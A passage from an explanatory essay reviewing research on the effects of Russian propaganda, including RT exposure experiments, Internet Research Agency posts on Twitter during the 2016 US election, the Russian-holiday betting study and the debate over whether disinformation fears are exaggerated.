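These articles rarely contained anything clearly false. Latvia was in fact requiring Russian-language schools to teach in Latvian and blocking Russian media. As with other malinformation, a reader could check each fact and still come away feeling more aggrieved.

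### Does it help to know that the source is Russian?

Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found a larger effect in an American study published in 2021. Exposure to RT made people 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want the United States to withdraw from its role as a cooperative global leader, even when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government funded RT. Exposure did not change people's opinions of the Russian government or of American domestic politics.

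In a randomised trial published in 2020, Todd Helmus and colleagues at RAND showed more than 1,500 American Facebook users political memes that Russia had used as propaganda. The memes provoked strong reactions along party lines. Revealing the source made people less likely to react positively to memes that matched their politics. A short media-literacy message also reduced the number of likes, but its effect on people who got their news from partisan outlets was not statistically significant.

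The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether naming the source helps. Few Americans would want their friends to see them liking a Russian meme, even if they agreed with it, but someone reading an RT article in private can still find it persuasive. Labels might therefore limit how far propaganda spreads while doing less to protect the people who still see it.

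### Who saw the 2016 campaign?

During the 2016 US presidential election, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency pretended to be Americans on social media. US investigators concluded that they wanted to help Donald Trump and divide the electorate. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined who saw the agency's posts. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign, then looked for posts from the Russian accounts among those sent by the accounts each person followed.

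The most exposed 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Most users saw the posts because ordinary people they followed had retweeted them, not because they followed the Russian accounts themselves.

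In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A few people received so many Russian posts that this average overstates what most people received. If exposure that month was as uneven as it was over the whole campaign, each person in the top 1% received about 280 Russian posts a day, while those in the bottom 90% averaged about one every 11 days.

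Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's positions on issues, their political polarisation or how they voted. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users for a month in late 2017, and also found no evidence that interacting with the Russian accounts substantially changed any of six political attitudes and behaviours. Bail's team suggested that the accounts mostly reached people who were already polarised, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022). But Bail's study began a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the Russian accounts.

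### What can these results rule out?

These findings are good evidence against the campaign on Twitter having transformed the opinions of a large share of users. A small effect is harder to rule out. If half of the 1,496 respondents had seen the Russian posts and the researchers had simply compared how the two halves voted, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about seven percentage points. Eady and colleagues could detect smaller effects because they knew each person's earlier attitudes. But only about 15 people in their sample had very heavy exposure, which is far too few to show what heavy exposure does.

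A much smaller effect could have decided the election. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by about 78,000 votes in total. Eady and colleagues estimate that at least 32 million American Twitter users could have seen the Russian posts. If those users were spread evenly across the country, about 2.8 million of them lived in the three states. Persuading 39,000 of those people (about 1.4%) to switch from Hillary Clinton to Trump would have been enough to produce his margin.

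A survey of 1,496 people could not rule that out, but the exposure figures make it unlikely. Most of the 2.8 million would have seen very few Russian posts, and the people who saw the most were mainly Republicans who already supported Trump. Professional campaign advertisements from the same election also barely changed opinions, even when people had to watch them.

The results also apply only to Twitter posts. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian content over two years. Russian military intelligence stole emails from Democrats, and the publication of those emails became a major news story. Someone who had never seen a Russian tweet could still have read about them in a newspaper. Eady and colleagues' research centre at New York University says the disinformation effort "may still have had consequences".

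### Looking for indirect effects

Studies that compare people who saw Russian posts with people who did not will miss any effect that reaches both groups. For example, a troll's claim might influence a journalist whose article millions of people read.

Almond and colleagues tried to detect such effects by using Russian public holidays. The trolls' activity on Twitter fell by 35% on these days, presumably because some staff were off work. Americans don't celebrate these holidays, so the fall should have nothing to do with events in the United States. If trolling affected the election, something should have changed in America on those days. In the betting markets on the 2016 election, the Democrats' odds of winning were best on Russian holidays and the Republicans' were worst.

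This is a clever way to separate the trolls' influence from the news they were reacting to, but the evidence is thin. The study used seven holidays a year, and its 2016 betting data covered only about two years, so a few days of unrelated good news for Democrats could have strongly affected the result. Betting odds also reflect gamblers' expectations, not voters' opinions. If trolls had been changing voters' minds, a day off should have slowed the change without reversing it. A brief improvement in the Democrats' odds fits better with gamblers reacting to the mood on Twitter that day.

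Individual cases can show how a false story spreads. In 2017, the Russian state channel Rossiya-1 falsely reported that Russia could disable any hostile ship or aircraft by jamming its electronics. British tabloids picked up the story, and then Fox News did. People shared the Fox article more than 27,000 times, according to Hoyle and Šlerka (2024), in *Cause for concern*. Few of those readers would have watched Rossiya-1, so a survey of its audience would have missed most of them. But the number of shares doesn't measure how many people believed the story or changed their view of Russia because of it.

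In at least one clear case, Russian operatives also changed what Americans did. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency used a Facebook page called Heart of Texas to advertise a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. It used another of its pages, United Muslims of America, to advertise a rally at the same place and time. People turned up to both and shouted at each other across the street. The confrontation probably would not have happened without the pages. However, the crowds were small, and those who came may well have already held strong views about Islam.

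### Are the fears exaggerated?

Some researchers think that public debate greatly overstates the harm done by online misinformation. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that it mainly reaches a fringe strongly motivated to look for it. In 2023, Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi warned against assuming that people believe whatever they see online, or that misinformation strongly influences what they do. For example, someone who shares a false story about a politician may have disliked that politician before seeing the story.

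Two studies from 2024 support this view. *Russia's covert propaganda network is largely ineffective, new study finds* (Stafford, 2024) describes research led by the University of Manchester on Russian outlets and imitation local news sites around that year's European elections. The researchers concluded that Russia's attempts to influence Western media and public opinion were largely failing, despite considerable investment. Becker (2024) describes a survey by the Technical University of Munich in which people who often used Facebook, YouTube or TikTok were slightly more likely to believe Russian claims about Ukraine. Use of other platforms was either unrelated to belief in these claims or linked to less of it. A general belief in conspiracy theories was a better predictor than platform use. This was a correlation, however, and years of propaganda could be one reason some people believe in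 conspiracies.

Hoyle and Šlerka think it is too early to say that Russian disinformation is failing. They point out that the KGB, the Soviet security service, treated influence as a long-term project, while researchers usually look for effects within minutes or weeks. Ladislav Bittman, who ran such operations for communist Czechoslovakia before defecting, said that the KGB judged a campaign by how much public discussion it caused and whether it led to political changes that helped the Soviet Union. Modern Russian propaganda has had successes by the first standard. Hoyle and Šlerka list politicians, journalists and influencers in several Western countries who have repeated Russian claims about Ukraine.

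A claim reaches more people when a prominent person repeats it. But a politician who opposes sending weapons to Ukraine may choose claims that support that position, and would have opposed sending them anyway. Changes in public opinion over several years are just as hard to interpret. The share of French people with a favourable view of the Soviet Union rose from 25% to 35% between 1964 and 1966, while the KGB was running operations in France. But President de Gaulle had also just made a state visit to the Soviet Union, and the Vietnam War was damaging the United States' reputation. Christopher Andrew, the historian who studied the KGB files, thought that its operations might have had some influence but were "doubtless not decisive".

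Much of this dispute depends on how quickly the effects of propaganda fade. Suppose a reader sees one article a week, and each article shifts their opinion by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. If nothing faded, the reader's opinion would move by 5.2 points in a year. If half of the accumulated effect faded every week, the total would never exceed 0.2 points, however long the campaign lasted. None of the studies of Russian propaganda described here measured this rate. Persuasive effects often fade considerably, as they did in the experiments with AI and human persuaders, but someone who sees propaganda every day has less time to forget it between exposures.

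The two sides are also concerned with different harms. Budak and colleagues accept that the risk is greatest among the small number of people who see the most extreme content, and they want platforms to be accountable for it. If propaganda made one heavy user in a thousand violent, its average effect on attitudes and its effect on an election would both be close to zero, but police would still have good reason to worry. A small average effect is more reassuring to an election official, unless the race is very close.

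### Did anyone measure reflection?

None of these studies measured whether the operation made people reflect less. The experiments in Sweden, the Netherlands and Latvia measured emotions, trust, perceived threats and identity. The RAND trial measured how people reacted to memes. The studies of Twitter users measured attitudes and political behaviour, and the holiday study used tweets and betting odds. These studies can show whether an operation had an effect, but not whether it did so in the way the standard account describes.

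The experiments with Russian articles also removed haste, which is supposed to be one of the things that prevent reflection. Participants had to spend at least two minutes reading, much longer than most people spend on a post, and they still became angry.

One result from Latvia suggests that people were judging what they read. In an exploratory analysis, the articles affected people's anger, fear and trust by making Latvia seem under threat, but only among those who found the articles accurate or agreed with them. We would expect this if readers decided whether an article was believable before reacting to it. But people rated accuracy after reading, so some may have become upset first and then decided that the article must be true.
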